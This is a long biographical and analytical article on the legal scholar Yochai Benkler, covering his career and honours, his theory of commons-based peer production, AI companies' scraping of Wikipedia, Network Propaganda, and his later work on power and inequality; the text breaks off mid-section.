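# Yochai Benkler: career, scholarship on the commons, and work on AI governance

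## Education, academic posts and honours

Yochai Benkler is an Israeli-American legal scholar at Harvard Law School who studies how law shapes the production of information, knowledge and culture. Much of his work concerns the commons. A commons is a resource that many people may use under shared rules, with no one holding the exclusive right to decide its use. With property, by contrast, an owner decides who may use the thing and on what terms. A public road is a commons because all drivers follow the same rules, such as the speed limit, and nobody needs an owner's consent to drive on it. Some commons are open to anyone, as the road is, while others are open only to a group, such as an irrigation channel shared by the farmers of one valley.

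Benkler is mainly interested in commons of information. The Ford Foundation (2011), which gave him a prize for this work, cited libraries and online communities as examples and described them as systems for preserving information for later generations. Benkler's idea is slightly different. A locked archive also preserves information, but it is not a commons because its keeper decides who gets in.

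Benkler is best known for his theory of commons-based peer production, his term for production by many people who choose their own tasks and share the result, without direction from a boss or market prices. He set it out in the article "Coase's Penguin" (2002) and the book *The Wealth of Networks* (2006). He has since turned to the wider question of how law distributes power in market economies, and in 2019 he argued that industry must not write the rules for artificial intelligence.

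### Training and legal practice

Before studying law, Benkler was a member and the treasurer of Kibbutz Shizafon, a communal settlement in southern Israel, from 1984 to 1987. His curriculum vitae from about 2009, *Yochai Benkler*, also lists military service from 1982 to 1986, overlapping with his time at the kibbutz. He earned an undergraduate law degree (LL.B.) from Tel Aviv University in 1991 and a J.D. from Harvard Law School in 1994. During his last two years of law school, he was also a teaching fellow at Harvard's undergraduate college.

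Benkler was an associate at the Boston firm Ropes & Gray in 1994–95 and joined the Massachusetts bar in 1995. He then spent a year as a law clerk to Justice Stephen Breyer of the United States Supreme Court. Clerks research cases and help draft opinions, and many law professors once held the job.

### New York University and Yale

Benkler began teaching at New York University School of Law in 1996 as an assistant professor. He became an associate professor in 1999 and a full professor in 2001. West Publishing published his first book, *Rules of the Road for the Information Superhighway*, on the law of electronic communications, in 1996.

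From 1997 to 2001 he also co-directed the school's JSD programme, a research doctorate in law. He ran the Information Law Institute from 2000 to 2003 and directed the Engelberg Center on Innovation Law and Policy. Innovation law covers patents as well as copyright, and both recur in his later writing.

Benkler then spent visiting years at Yale Law School in 2001–02 and Harvard in 2002–03, and both schools later hired him. He joined Yale first, in 2003, and stayed for four years, holding its Joseph M. Field '55 professorship. Yale University Press published *The Wealth of Networks* during that time.

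### The move to Harvard

In 2007 Harvard Law School announced that Benkler had accepted a tenured position and would start that autumn. He was the school's twentieth tenured or tenure-track recruit in four academic years. Elena Kagan, then the dean, called him "a pathbreaking scholar whose work challenges current thinking" about how society regulates ideas and information. She also said the range of disciplines in his work made the appointment important for the whole university as well as the law school.

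*HLS Nabs Benkler From Yale*, Tiu's article in the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson*, reports the views of John Palfrey, executive director of the Berkman Center, Harvard's research centre on the internet and society. Palfrey said that Benkler's most important work dealt with the internet's effect on democracy, and credited him with explaining why Wikipedia and open-source software succeed. He said Benkler had shown that people have motives for creating things of economic value beyond those that Ronald Coase, the economist of the firm, and others before him had allowed for. He also mentioned Benkler's work on how patents affect the development of software and drugs.

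Charles Nesson, the Center's founder, said that Benkler had been "a member of our Berkman team right from the beginning", so the connection began about ten years before the appointment. Nesson considered him one of the most powerful thinkers in the field. This praise came from future colleagues welcoming him, so it is weak evidence of merit. Palfrey's remarks, which put democracy ahead of economics, are still a useful record of what specialists valued in Benkler in 2007.

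Benkler wrote to Tiu that his work lay where several quite distinct fields meet, so he had spent years "talking to many people who don't naturally talk to each other". At Harvard, he hoped to start conversations between them that might not otherwise happen.

He has held the Jack N. and Lillian R. Berkman chair of Entrepreneurial Legal Studies since 2007. The Berkman Center announced then that he would also become a faculty co-director.

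### The Berkman Klein Center

The Center was founded in 1997 with a gift from Jack and Lillian Berkman, for whom Benkler's chair is also named. It began as a research centre of the law school, and Harvard made it university-wide in 2008. In 2016 Michael R. Klein, a lawyer and businessman who had studied at the law school, gave it $15 million, and it became the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. By then its community had grown to more than 500 people from 40 countries, according to the Center's announcement of the gift, *Michael R. Klein Supports Future of Cyberspace Exploration and Study*.

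People at the Center do academic research and also build tools, including Lumen, a database of requests to remove material from the internet. In the Center's Cyberlaw Clinic, law students earn course credit by giving clients free legal help under the supervision of licensed attorneys.

A faculty co-director sits on the board that governs the Center. When the Berkman Center added five professors to the board, it explained that the directors set the overall vision and make the main decisions on money, research, staff and governance, which an executive director carries out. Benkler was then one of six continuing directors, who together with the chair, William "Terry" Fisher, and the new members made a board of twelve. As a co-director, Benkler shares in the Center's major decisions but does not head it, and its publications do not necessarily represent his views.

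### The Program on Law and Political Economy

Benkler is also faculty director of the law school's Program on Law and Political Economy, a post closer to his present research than his other directorship. Harvard Law School's *Law and Political Economy* defines the subject as the study of how law structures power in market societies and how the economy and the political order structure each other. Courses in the subject range from property and labour law to the legal design of money.

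The programme, known as LPE@HLS, receives money from the Hewlett Foundation, a private American grant-maker. One of its aims is to train students and new academics to treat political economy as an integral part of law. It was running by 2023, when it advertised postdoctoral fellowships for the following summer. Its current staff list includes seven student fellows for 2026–27 and twelve affiliated faculty members.

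Benkler still holds both directorships. His Harvard Law School faculty page, *Yochai Benkler*, lists them with the Berkman chair and announces a book on the origins of capitalism for 2027. The byline of his September post, *A Social Theory of Law in Capitalism* (Benkler, 2026), lists the chair and the programme but not the Center. The omission probably means little, since bylines are short and the post was about law and political economy.

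Outside the university, he has served on the boards of Fight for the Future, which campaigns on internet policy, and the FreedomBox Foundation, and on the Open Society Foundations' board for United States programmes. In his curriculum vitae of about 2009, he listed himself as an adviser to Public Knowledge, a Washington group that works on copyright and internet policy, and to the Sunlight Foundation, which promotes openness in Congress. Klein, who later donated to the Center, co-founded the Sunlight Foundation in 2005.

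### Honours

Public Knowledge was also among the first organisations to honour Benkler, and lists him among the 2006 winners of its IP3 award, named after three meanings of "IP" (intellectual property, information policy and Internet Protocol). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, gave him its Pioneer Award in 2007. Its announcement, *Mark Cuban, Fred von Lohmann to Square Off at Award Ceremony*, quoted the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who had called Benkler "the leading intellectual of the information age". Benkler and those honouring him belonged to a small circle. The EFF panel that chose the winners included Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, which is a standard example of peer production. The two prizes are good evidence of Benkler's standing among campaigners for the freer use of information, but weaker evidence about his scholarship.

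For that, the academic prizes are a better guide. Four scholarly bodies honoured *The Wealth of Networks* or the research around it:

- Fordham University's McGannon Center chose the book for its 2006 award, and its director, Philip Napoli, told Sassi that it had already proved enormously important.
- The American Political Science Association (APSA) gave it the Don K. Price Award, as recorded in APSA's *Organized Section 15*.
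- The American Sociological Association's section on communication and information technologies, now called CITAMS, lists it in CITAMS's *Book Award*.
- The Oxford Internet Institute, part of the University of Oxford, gave Benkler a lifetime award for his study of the internet and of information goods.

Responding to the last of these, Benkler said in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Internet Scholar Yochai Benkler Receives Lifetime Achievement Award* (2012) that whether life in a networked society would be liberating or dystopian was "still very much in the balance".

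Benkler's most recent honour is the 2026 Doris Graber award from the APSA Political Communication Division, for *Network Propaganda* (2018), which he wrote with Robert Faris and Hal Roberts. The award goes to a book from the previous ten years, and impact over time is a major criterion.

| Year | Giver and award | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Public Knowledge, IP3 Award | Advancing the public interest in information law and policy |
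| 2006 | McGannon Center, Fordham University, Donald McGannon Award | *The Wealth of Networks*, for social and ethical relevance in communications policy research |
| 2006 | *Strategy & Business* magazine, best business book about the future | *The Wealth of Networks* |
| 2007 | EFF, Pioneer Award | Research on how law affects information and culture, including the theory of decentralised production |
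| 2007 | APSA, Don K. Price Award | *The Wealth of Networks*, as best book on science, technology and environmental politics |
| 2008 | American Sociological Association section, now CITAMS, Book Award | *The Wealth of Networks* |
| 2011 | Ford Foundation, Visionaries Award | Work on the information commons; $100,000 to each of 12 winners |
| 2012 | Oxford Internet Institute, Lifetime Achievement Award | Contribution to the study and public understanding of the internet |
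| 2013 | APSA, best article in information technology and politics | "A Tale of Two Blogospheres", with Aaron Shaw, on left- and right-wing political blogs |
| 2026 | APSA Political Communication Division, Doris Graber Outstanding Book Award | *Network Propaganda*, with Robert Faris and Hal Roberts |

Published lists give different years for three of these awards. Some put the Ford award in 2012, but the Ford Foundation announced it on 29 April 2011, as part of its 75th anniversary. Some date the Price Award to 2009, but APSA lists Benkler as the 2007 winner and Steven Epstein, with a book on medical research, as the 2009 winner. Harvard Law School dates the article prize to 2012, while APSA's *Information Technology and Politics Section Award* lists it under 2013. The Berkman Center's notice, *Shaw and Benkler win Best Published Article Award*, explains the difference. The article appeared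 in 2012, and its authors were among the 2013 award recipients.

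## The theory of the commons and peer production, 1998–2006

### Radio, copyright and control of communication

Benkler's work on the commons began with radio. Two people who transmit on the same frequency in the same place can drown each other out, so governments limit who may transmit. Since 1927 a United States federal agency, now the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), had divided the radio spectrum into channels and issued licences to use them. Economists, including Coase, had long argued that the government should sell the channels as private property instead. By the mid-1990s this was becoming the standard view.

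Benkler (1997), in *Overcoming Agoraphobia*, argued that a licence and a property right have much the same effect, because each lets one holder decide who uses a channel and forbids everyone else to transmit on it. He proposed treating part of the radio spectrum as a commons, like a public road, so that anyone could buy a transmitter and use it under shared rules. Traditional broadcasting needed exclusive channels because it sent one strong signal over a narrow band. Newer digital devices could share a wide band and avoid interference by following common technical standards, much as computers on the internet do.

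The FCC had opened one such band in January 1997, about as wide as the whole allocation for high-definition television, but the new devices had no legal protection from interference and had to give way to licensed users. Benkler feared that these limits would hold back the technology before anyone could judge it. He also thought that once companies had paid for exclusive channels and built networks around them, the government could no longer change course.

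Benkler thought a market in shared-band equipment might serve people better than a market in spectrum, but that economic theory could not decide between them. His stronger argument was political. The owner of a network decides what it offers, and users choose from those options. On a network without an owner, users have more reason to decide for themselves what they want to say and hear. He concluded that a society that values personal autonomy and open debate should keep a significant part of its communications free of control by any government or company.

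In *Free as the Air to Common Use* (1999), Benkler applied the same reasoning to copyright. The title comes from Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1918 that knowledge, once its author has shared it, is generally free for all to use. Benkler thought American law was abandoning this principle, and called the change "enclosure", the old word for the fencing of common land. One of his examples was a lawsuit by *The Washington Post* and the *Los Angeles Times* against Free Republic, a website where conservatives posted and argued about news stories. The newspapers wanted to stop users from posting their articles, even for political debate.

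Benkler argued that copyright restricts speech because the state forbids everyone except the owner to use a work in certain ways. He wanted courts to demand as good a justification for copyright as for other regulation of the media. He also predicted that stronger rights would concentrate production in large companies such as Disney and Time Warner. He was especially critical of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to break a digital lock even when the user had a legal right to the material behind it.

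Both papers are about who needs permission to communicate. Benkler had joined the two subjects in *The Commons as a Neglected Factor of Information Policy* (1998), where he argued that government control and private ownership both tend to centralise information production, and that a commons may be a better way to decentralise it. He had not yet shown that people could produce anything substantial without an owner or a manager. If they could not, free access to channels and texts would matter much less.

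### Coase's firm and the puzzle of Linux

Benkler (2002), in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, took up that question, starting from a 1937 paper in which Coase asked why firms exist. If markets work well, a car maker could buy every part and every hour of labour separately, as needed. Coase answered that using a market has costs, because buyers must find sellers, agree on prices and enforce contracts. A firm avoids many of these transaction costs by hiring people and telling them what to do. Management also has costs, which rise as the firm grows, so a firm stops growing when managing one more task would cost more than buying the result from someone else.

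This left prices and managers' orders as the two ways of organising production, and Linux fitted neither. Linux is an operating system, the software that runs a computer's basic functions, and its mascot is the penguin in Benkler's title. Linus Torvalds began writing its core in 1991, and thousands of programmers later worked on it. Anyone may use, copy and change the code. A few contributors were following an employer's instructions, but most had no boss assigning them tasks. Some hoped the work would bring them consulting contracts, but that did not explain why they chose one task over another.

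Benkler added a third mode of production to Coase's comparison. If people can organise an activity among themselves at a lower cost than a market or a firm can, he reasoned, peer production will emerge. He combined this with the economist Harold Demsetz's account of property, in which property rights develop when they are worth more than they cost to set up and enforce. The two comparisons give six forms of production:

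| Cheapest way to organise the activity | Property rights are worth their cost | Property rights cost more than they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Markets (farmers' markets) | Commons (ideas, facts, roads) |
| Management | Firms (cars, shoes) | Common property shared by a group (Swiss pastures) |
| Peer production | Peer production within a company (Xerox's Eureka) | Commons-based peer production (NASA's Clickworkers) |

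Xerox's repair technicians used a system called Eureka to post fixes for faulty photocopiers and review one another's answers. They received credit but no extra pay. Xerox owned the system, so it was not a commons. In the Clickworkers project, tens of thousands of volunteers, often working for five minutes at a time, marked craters on Mars, a job that would normally occupy full-time scientists.

Benkler limited the theory to information, such as software, news and scientific data. One person can use a program without stopping anyone else from using it, which is not true of a car. He did not expect peer production to replace firms or markets, or think it was always the better choice, even for information.

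### Matching people to tasks

Benkler saw the main advantage of peer production as letting people choose their own tasks. To set a wage or assign a job, an employer has to describe workers in simple terms, such as a job title or a qualification, which leave out much of what matters. Benkler pointed out that law firms paid new graduates similar salaries although their ability and motivation varied widely. Volunteers know more about their own skills, interests and free time than an employer does. They can also misjudge themselves, so a project needs a way to catch bad work.

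An open project also gives people more materials to work with, while employees mostly use what their own firm owns. Someone at another firm may be better suited to a task, but the two firms will make a deal only if the benefit exceeds the cost of arranging it.

Suppose two firms each have 5 employees and 5 databases, and employees may use only their own firm's databases. Each firm has 5 × 5 = 25 possible pairings of a person with a database, which makes 50 in all. If both firms put their employees and databases into one open pool, there are 10 × 10 = 100 pairings. The 50 new ones each join a person from one firm with a database from the other. If the best person to work on a database is at the other firm, the pool allows that match without a contract.

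The illustration leaves out the value of each pairing. Most of the new ones may be useless, and people must still find the good ones. A larger pool is also harder to coordinate, brings in more incompetent or malicious people, and leads some contributors to duplicate each other's work. Benkler acknowledged all these problems, though he thought duplication also had benefits, since several attempts at one problem give a project more solutions to choose from. The arithmetic would not work for ten lathes, because only one person can use a lathe at a time.

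It also leaves out teamwork, which Benkler included in his example of two people and two resources. He counted every way in which one or both people could use one or both resources. There are 2 options if each person can use only their own resource, and 9 if the people and resources are pooled. The same method would give the pool of ten more than a million options, against 1,922 for the two separate firms. These totals reveal little about output, and Benkler did not offer a formula for it. He concluded only that the benefits of a larger pool can grow faster than the pool.

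### What a project needs, and why people contribute

Benkler set three conditions for a successful project. It must be modular, meaning that people can work on its parts separately and at different times. Most of the parts must be small enough for someone to finish one in a spare half hour. Checking the parts and putting them together must also take little effort. An encyclopedia meets these conditions well, since one person can correct a date while another writes a new article, but a novel doesn't, because readers expect its chapters to form a whole.

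Projects checked and combined contributions in different ways. Torvalds and other senior developers reviewed changes to the core of Linux, so some hierarchy remained. On Slashdot, a technology news site, users rated one another's comments. The Clickworkers software averaged many people's markings of the same crater, so one careless volunteer did little harm. Wikipedia relied on a shared norm of objectivity.

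To explain why people would do any of this unpaid, Benkler divided the reward for an activity into three parts. In simplified form:

R = M + H + SP

R is the total reward, M is money, H is the pleasure of the activity itself, and SP is the social and psychological reward, such as respect or companionship. The parts can affect one another. A dinner guest who offers to pay the host will probably not be invited again, because the money spoils the social meaning of the meal. Money also matters less to people who already have enough of it, so a wealthy person might volunteer at a soup kitchen but refuse a paid job there.

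The case for using volunteers is stronger when tasks are small. Five minutes of marking craters may be worth less than the cost of agreeing a price and making the payment. No firm would buy such work, but a project can still use it if organising volunteers costs less than the work is worth.

Benkler thought the usual objection to a commons, that people will take from it without contributing, mattered little for information, because copying a program does not use it up. He worried more that someone would take over the common work for private gain and discourage the people who had made it. This may have happened at the internet company AOL, where volunteer moderators left after they realised that their work was making the company more valuable. The GNU General Public License partly protects free software by requiring anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it open on the same terms.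 Yet Linux developers kept contributing even when others made fortunes from Linux, and Benkler left the question of when such profits discourage volunteers to later research.

Benkler supported the theory with cases, most of them successes, and did not compare peer production with firms doing the same work. The article therefore explains how and under what conditions peer production can work, but not how often it will do better than a firm.

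### *The Wealth of Networks*

In *The Wealth of Networks* (2006), Benkler combined this economic theory with his earlier concern with control of communication. He wrote that for about 150 years, reaching a large audience had required expensive equipment, from mechanical presses to television transmitters and satellites. Those who paid for the equipment had to justify the expense, so in market economies they produced mainly for sale. Benkler called this the industrial information economy.

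In what Benkler called the networked information economy, individuals own the equipment needed to produce and share information, and about a billion people already had the necessary computers and connections. Many would still work for money, but they no longer needed an investor's backing to reach the public. As examples of large-scale cooperation, Benkler cited the 50,000 volunteers who wrote Wikipedia and the 4.5 million who lent spare computing power to SETI@home, a search for signals from extraterrestrial life. Other people published web pages without a common plan, but together those pages could answer almost any search engine query.

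Benkler argued that democracies had often given up plans for more equality or more democratic workplaces because markets seemed too productive to disturb. He thought that cheap computers had loosened this limit, at least for information, and that societies could now pursue their political values further.

Benkler began with autonomy, by which he meant what people can do in practice as well as what the law lets them choose. He argued that people could now publish their own work, find information without relying on the mass media, and start projects with strangers that none of them could manage alone. They would also see more ways to live. He thought philosophers who prefer a narrower idea of autonomy could still accept part of the argument, because media owners would have less power to shape what people know about their choices.

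The argument from democracy starts from the mass media, where a small number of owners and editors select what everyone else sees. Benkler expected a "networked public sphere" to grow up alongside the mass media, in which many more people could raise issues and answer back. He knew that earlier claims of this kind had drawn heavy criticism, and he tried to base his own on how people were using the network. The argument from justice is that software, textbooks and research that anyone may use freely are also available to people who could not afford to buy them, including those in poor countries.

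Benkler thought these outcomes would depend largely on law. He rejected the idea that a technology determines how a society uses it. Printing, for example, did more for literacy where religion encouraged people to read for themselves. He described how, between 1995 and 1998, Congress rewrote telecommunications law for the first time in sixty years, lengthened copyright and made some infringement by individual users a crime. He expected Hollywood, the recording industry and other established companies to keep pressing for rules that protected their business. He also wrote that peer production would bring its political benefits only if it became part of life for a large share of the people online, not just a few enthusiasts.

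In the law review article *Cultural Environmentalism and The Wealth of Networks*, Frischmann called the book "tremendously ambitious" and quoted the scholar Dan Hunter, who thought it came close to a general theory of information policy.

### The wager with Nicholas Carr

In July 2006, the writer Nicholas Carr questioned on his blog whether volunteers would remain important once companies began to pay for the same work. Benkler replied there, offering to bet him dinner on the outcome. In 2011, they would check whether unpaid contributors or paid workers produced the content of the most influential websites.

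In May 2012 Carr claimed victory because companies were by then producing the most popular blogs and videos. Benkler answered that Carr could win only by counting social media as commercial content. Mathew Ingram, a technology journalist, sided with Benkler, arguing that unpaid users created most of the value of Facebook and Twitter. In 2021 the researchers Alex Pazaitis and Vasilis Kostakis proposed splitting the bill, with Carr paying for the main course and Benkler for the dessert.

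The wager has no agreed result, partly because its terms covered who did the work but not who owned the site. Facebook's users, for example, write posts without pay, while Facebook controls the site and keeps the profits. Carr was wrong to expect paid work to push volunteers aside on such sites, but the sites' success did little for the commons.

### The objection from power

The political scientist Henry Farrell made a broader criticism in 2017. He argued that Coase's theory assumes people adopt whichever form of organisation is most efficient, but that powerful companies can block an efficient form if it threatens their profits. In Farrell's view, Benkler left out power by borrowing from Coase, and so failed to foresee the rise of Google, Facebook and Amazon. Farrell also thought that peer production had largely failed.

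In *Of Penguins and Power* (2017), Benkler disputed the claim that peer production had failed. Wikipedia and free software had lasted, and researchers had documented many other projects. He conceded that peer production had not become critical infrastructure far beyond those two fields. Diaspora, a volunteer-built social network, was the standard example of failure. In *Peer Production, the Commons, and the Future of the Firm* (2017), an article for management scholars, he gave more weight to the successes. Peer production had by then lasted 25 years, and standard economic models had not allowed for it.

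On the question of power, Benkler replied that he had written the 2002 article for economists, many of whom did not believe that large groups could cooperate without prices or bosses. He had wanted to use assumptions they already accepted to show that it was possible. His work on radio, copyright and telecommunications had dealt with power throughout, and in *The Wealth of Networks* he had warned that established companies would resist.

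The record supports most of this reply. Farrell's reading has some basis in the 2002 article, where Benkler wrote that peer production "will emerge" when it costs less than the alternatives. But the early papers and the book are plainly about struggles for control. Benkler admitted a narrower mistake. He had expected the companies that built tools for users to help weaken the old media industries, and had underestimated how powerful those companies would become as incumbents themselves. He also called privacy a long-standing blind spot in his work. His later doubts about technology as a route to freedom developed from the same problem.

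In *Commons-Based Peer Production in the Work of Yochai Benkler*, Papadimitropoulos noted that Benkler confined peer production almost entirely to information but hoped it would come to govern as much of the world as possible. Papadimitropoulos found no strategy for getting from shared software to the production of food, cars or steel. This criticism challenges Benkler's wider political hopes but does not undermine his explanation of Linux and Wikipedia.

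### AI companies and Wikipedia's volunteers

Generative AI is a new test of these arguments because companies train AI systems on large collections of text, including Wikipedia, and sell access to those systems. In *Mining the commons*, Khattar and Kostakis (2026) argue that these companies take value from volunteers and return little of it. Kostakis also helped judge the wager.

Their evidence is mainly about traffic. The bandwidth used to download images and other media from Wikimedia, the group of projects that includes Wikipedia, has risen 50 per cent since January 2024. Scrapers, which copy pages automatically, account for 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic. Small donations from readers have long paid for the servers, so donors were in effect subsidising AI companies. In November 2025 Wikipedia's founder, Jimmy Wales, publicly urged the companies to stop scraping and pay for access.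 The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, now has paid agreements with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others.

Benkler's theory helps to separate the problem of server costs from that of volunteers' motivation. Copying an article does not use it up, but servers have limited capacity, and heavy use by one visitor raises the cost of serving the rest. A fee can solve that problem. It is harder to know whether volunteers will respond to AI companies' profits by leaving, as AOL's moderators did, or carry on, as Linux developers did. Khattar and Kostakis consider the scraping legal but unfair, partly because contributors cannot allow public uses of their work while refusing corporate ones. They show that scraping costs Wikipedia money, but they offer no evidence that editors are leaving or that AI is weakening their motives to contribute.

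Khattar and Kostakis accept that AI companies should pay, and propose a "commons levy" on heavy commercial use. They worry that Wikipedia could come to depend on a few large customers, who could then influence it by threatening to leave. They would cap the share of the budget that any one company or industry provides, and reserve some of the money for smaller language editions and for supporting contributors. They also want volunteers to have a say in the agreements. Benkler's 2002 theory gives a reason for including them, since people may accept that others profit from their work if the money helps maintain the commons, but are more likely to stop contributing if they feel a company has taken it over.

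## From cooperation to power, 2007 to the present

### *The Penguin and the Leviathan*

At Harvard, Benkler led the Berkman Center's Cooperation Project, and much of his first book for general readers, *The Penguin and the Leviathan* (2011), came out of that research, according to the center's *The Penguin and the Leviathan on Bookshelves Now*. The penguin in the title is again the mascot of Linux, and the Leviathan is the all-powerful state that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people needed to keep them from fighting one another. Benkler had already explained why volunteers write software and encyclopedias. He now argued that their motives are ordinary and also found offline, and that many institutions work badly because their designers assumed that people are selfish.

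Spinuzzi (2011), in *Reading :: The Penguin and the Leviathan*, wrote that Benkler thought this assumption had spread widely, from economic theory to harsh criminal sentences and top-down management. Benkler gave examples in a talk that October, which David Weinberger summarised in Joho the Blog's *Yochai Benkler on his new book*. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker had modelled crime as a choice between the gain from an offence and the cost of the penalty, which favours longer sentences. Other economists assumed that executives would neglect shareholders unless companies paid them in stock options. Benkler said such pay had not served shareholders well.

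His main experimental example was a study by the psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues, who used the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. Each player earns more by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both earn less than if they had cooperated. Ross's team told some people that they were playing the Community Game and others that they were playing the Wall Street Game. The rules were the same, but about 70 per cent began by cooperating under the first name and 30 per cent under the second.

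Benkler concluded that many people will cooperate if they think others expect it, so institutions should make that expectation clear. Institutions must also deal with the 30 per cent who did not cooperate even in the Community Game. Rewards can reduce cooperation. In a 2008 study of blood donation, more people gave blood when they could give their payment away. Fairness matters too, though people disagree about what is fair. Benkler cited research on cement trucking firms. Some firms said they paid for performance, and others said they paid for time. Firms that described their pay accurately had fewer accidents, whichever system they claimed to use.

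Harvard Law School's *In new book Benkler makes the case for prosocial systems design* lists some of his working examples, including Maine's lobster fishers, Southwest Airlines and a Toyota car plant in California. In the New York Journal of Books' *The Penguin and the Leviathan*, the reviewer found the argument for cooperation convincing but thought the book fell slightly short of its aim.

At the talk, a listener objected that more cooperation would not fix the banks, because powerful interests supported them. Benkler agreed that change would take a lot of work. He also said that he had studied what motivates individuals, not how organisations behave, and that the book had little to say about policy. Experiments in which two strangers play by equal rules cannot explain what happens when one side has the power to set them.

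### New points of control

Benkler was already working on that problem. In the same year, *Networks of Power, Degrees of Freedom* (Benkler, 2011) proposed a general framework for describing who can influence whom and how much freedom that leaves people. *Degrees of Freedom, Dimensions of Power* (Benkler, 2016) applied these ideas to the internet. Benkler defined power as the capacity to change what someone else does, believes or obtains. Power is not bad in itself, and spreading it widely can help criminals as well as citizens.

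He compared two attempts to stop a program. In March 2000 AOL tried to withdraw Gnutella, a file-sharing program that two of its employees had released a day earlier. The attempt failed because the code was free software and other people had already begun to develop it. In February 2014 Apple rejected a game mocking the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. iPhone owners normally get programs through Apple's app store, so the rejection was enough to keep the game off their phones.

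Benkler described similar points of control in mobile networks, home broadband, remote data storage and the collection of personal data. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindle e-readers after finding that the seller lacked the rights. Users' preferences also strengthened some companies. Netflix wanted web browsers to include digital locks against copying. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind Firefox, had long opposed such locks but accepted them in 2014 because it feared losing users who wanted to watch Netflix. Free software had lasted, as Benkler had predicted, but its makers had little influence over the rest of the network.

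Benkler still favoured technical remedies, such as wireless networks owned by their users and strong encryption by default. But he thought every safeguard, whether a law, a contract or software, would sometimes fail. He believed people would be safer with several imperfect safeguards, because they could then get around whoever controlled any single route.

National security was an especially hard case because secrecy hides abuses from the people who might challenge them. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents about its mass surveillance. Benkler responded with "A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers" (2014), which Harvard Law School lists among his representative publications. The paper proposed a new criminal-law defence for people who leak secrets in the reasonable belief that they are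 exposing serious lawbreaking or error to the public. The argument for it rests on the failure of official checks. Benkler later wrote that the security agencies were too complex and opaque for legal oversight to work well, and that courts had been reluctant to correct abuses after 2001. One difficulty is that a court would judge the leak only after the secrets were out.

### *Network Propaganda*

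In *The Wealth of Networks*, Benkler expected the internet to let many more people take part in public debate. In 2019, The American Prospect described him as "far less sanguine". After Donald Trump won the 2016 presidential election, many commentators blamed the internet for spreading false news. They pointed to Russian agents, Facebook's system for choosing what users see, and teenagers in Macedonia who ran fake news sites for advertising money, among others.

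In *Network Propaganda*, Benkler, Faris and Roberts (2018) tested these explanations on just under four million political stories from more than 40,000 online sources. The stories date from the spring of 2015 to January 2018, the end of Trump's first year in office. The team collected them with Media Cloud, an open system for studying online news that the Berkman Klein Center and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed together.

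The team drew three kinds of map, with a circle for each news source:

- For the open web, they placed two sources closer together the more often their stories linked to each other. They made a circle larger when more sources linked to it.
- For Twitter, they connected two sources each time one account shared stories from both on the same day, and sized the circles by the number of tweets.
- For Facebook, which released only total shares, they kept the Twitter layout and changed the sizes of the circles.

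Benkler and his colleagues classified sources politically by who shared them on Twitter, not by their content. A source counted as left-wing if people who had retweeted Hillary Clinton shared it at least four times as often as people who had retweeted Donald Trump. The reverse ratio made it right-wing, and a ratio of about three to two in either direction made it centre-left or centre-right.

This is how links from other media were divided before the election and in the ten months after it:

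| Audience of the source | Share of links before the election | Share of links after the election |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 20% | 18% |
| Centre-left | 43% | 46% |
| Centre | 18% | 21% |
| Centre-right | 4% | 3% |
| Right | 14% | 12% |

The centre-right's 4 per cent stands out. Readers and writers on the left gave much of their attention to long-established outlets nearer the centre. *The Washington Post* received links from 5,100 sources and *The New York Times* from 5,026. On the right, Breitbart led with 1,990, followed by Fox News with 1,967. Sources on the right tended to receive more attention the further right they were. This pattern was stronger on social media, especially Facebook, where Breitbart had more than four times as many shares as Fox before the election. Removing accounts that looked automated made no important difference to the maps.

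Benkler and colleagues found plenty of false partisan stories on the left too, and an audience for them. But left-wing sites shared readers with news organisations that checked facts, which made it harder for a false story to spread far. Right-wing outlets shared readers with few such organisations, and an outlet that contradicted a popular story risked losing its audience. The team called this the propaganda feedback loop. In early 2016, for example, Breitbart repeatedly accused Fox of being weak on immigration. Fox's standing with conservatives fell, and it recovered only as right-wing media united behind Trump.

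The loop was older than social media. Pyo (2019), in a review of the book, dates the loop's beginnings to the rise of conservative talk radio in 1988 and the launch of Fox News in 1996. Benkler and colleagues concluded that the main causes lay in American politics and the media business. They accepted that Russian interference was real but thought it mostly added to stories Americans were already spreading.

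The maps are strong evidence that the right was separate, but they cannot establish which side was more accurate. A conservative reader could interpret them as showing a few honest outlets standing apart from a liberal press. Benkler and his colleagues anticipated this objection and answered that anyone who makes it must explain how the sources conservatives trust most, such as Fox and the radio host Rush Limbaugh, are equivalent to the BBC or *The New York Times*. That reply will not persuade someone who already distrusts *The New York Times*. The better answer is in their case studies, which compared how outlets on each side reported and corrected particular stories.

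The study's funding may also concern some readers. The Open Society Foundations, founded by George Soros, a major donor to Democrats, paid for the original election research. Benkler has served on the board of their United States programmes. However, the team based the outlets' political labels on users' behaviour rather than on its own judgement, and other researchers can use Media Cloud to check the work.

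Pyo accepted the diagnosis but found the remedies weak. Benkler and colleagues blame Fox and talk radio, yet many of their proposals concern the internet, such as rules for political advertising online. They also urge journalists to aim for accountable truth-seeking instead of treating both sides alike. Pyo pointed out that right-wing outlets were unlikely to adopt this standard, so the gap could grow. Benkler and colleagues had largely conceded the point, writing that small technical fixes would not be enough and that a solution would probably require lasting political change.

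### Technology and inequality

Benkler applied the same reasoning to the economy in *The Role of Technology in Political Economy*, three short essays on how far technology explains the growth of inequality. He published them in July 2018 on a blog about law and political economy, the subject of the programme he now directs at Harvard.

The most influential theory among economists holds that new technology raises the value of skilled workers. This fitted the United States in the 1980s, when pay rose with years of schooling. But in the 1990s, pay improved at the top and bottom and stagnated in the middle. The economist David Autor and colleagues explained the change by distinguishing routine tasks from others. Machines can enter data or pull a lever on an assembly line, but are less able to do accounting that requires creativity or clean a messy storeroom. A related theory, about superstars,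 holds that technology lets the best athletes or managers serve a worldwide market, so being slightly better than a rival brings much higher pay.

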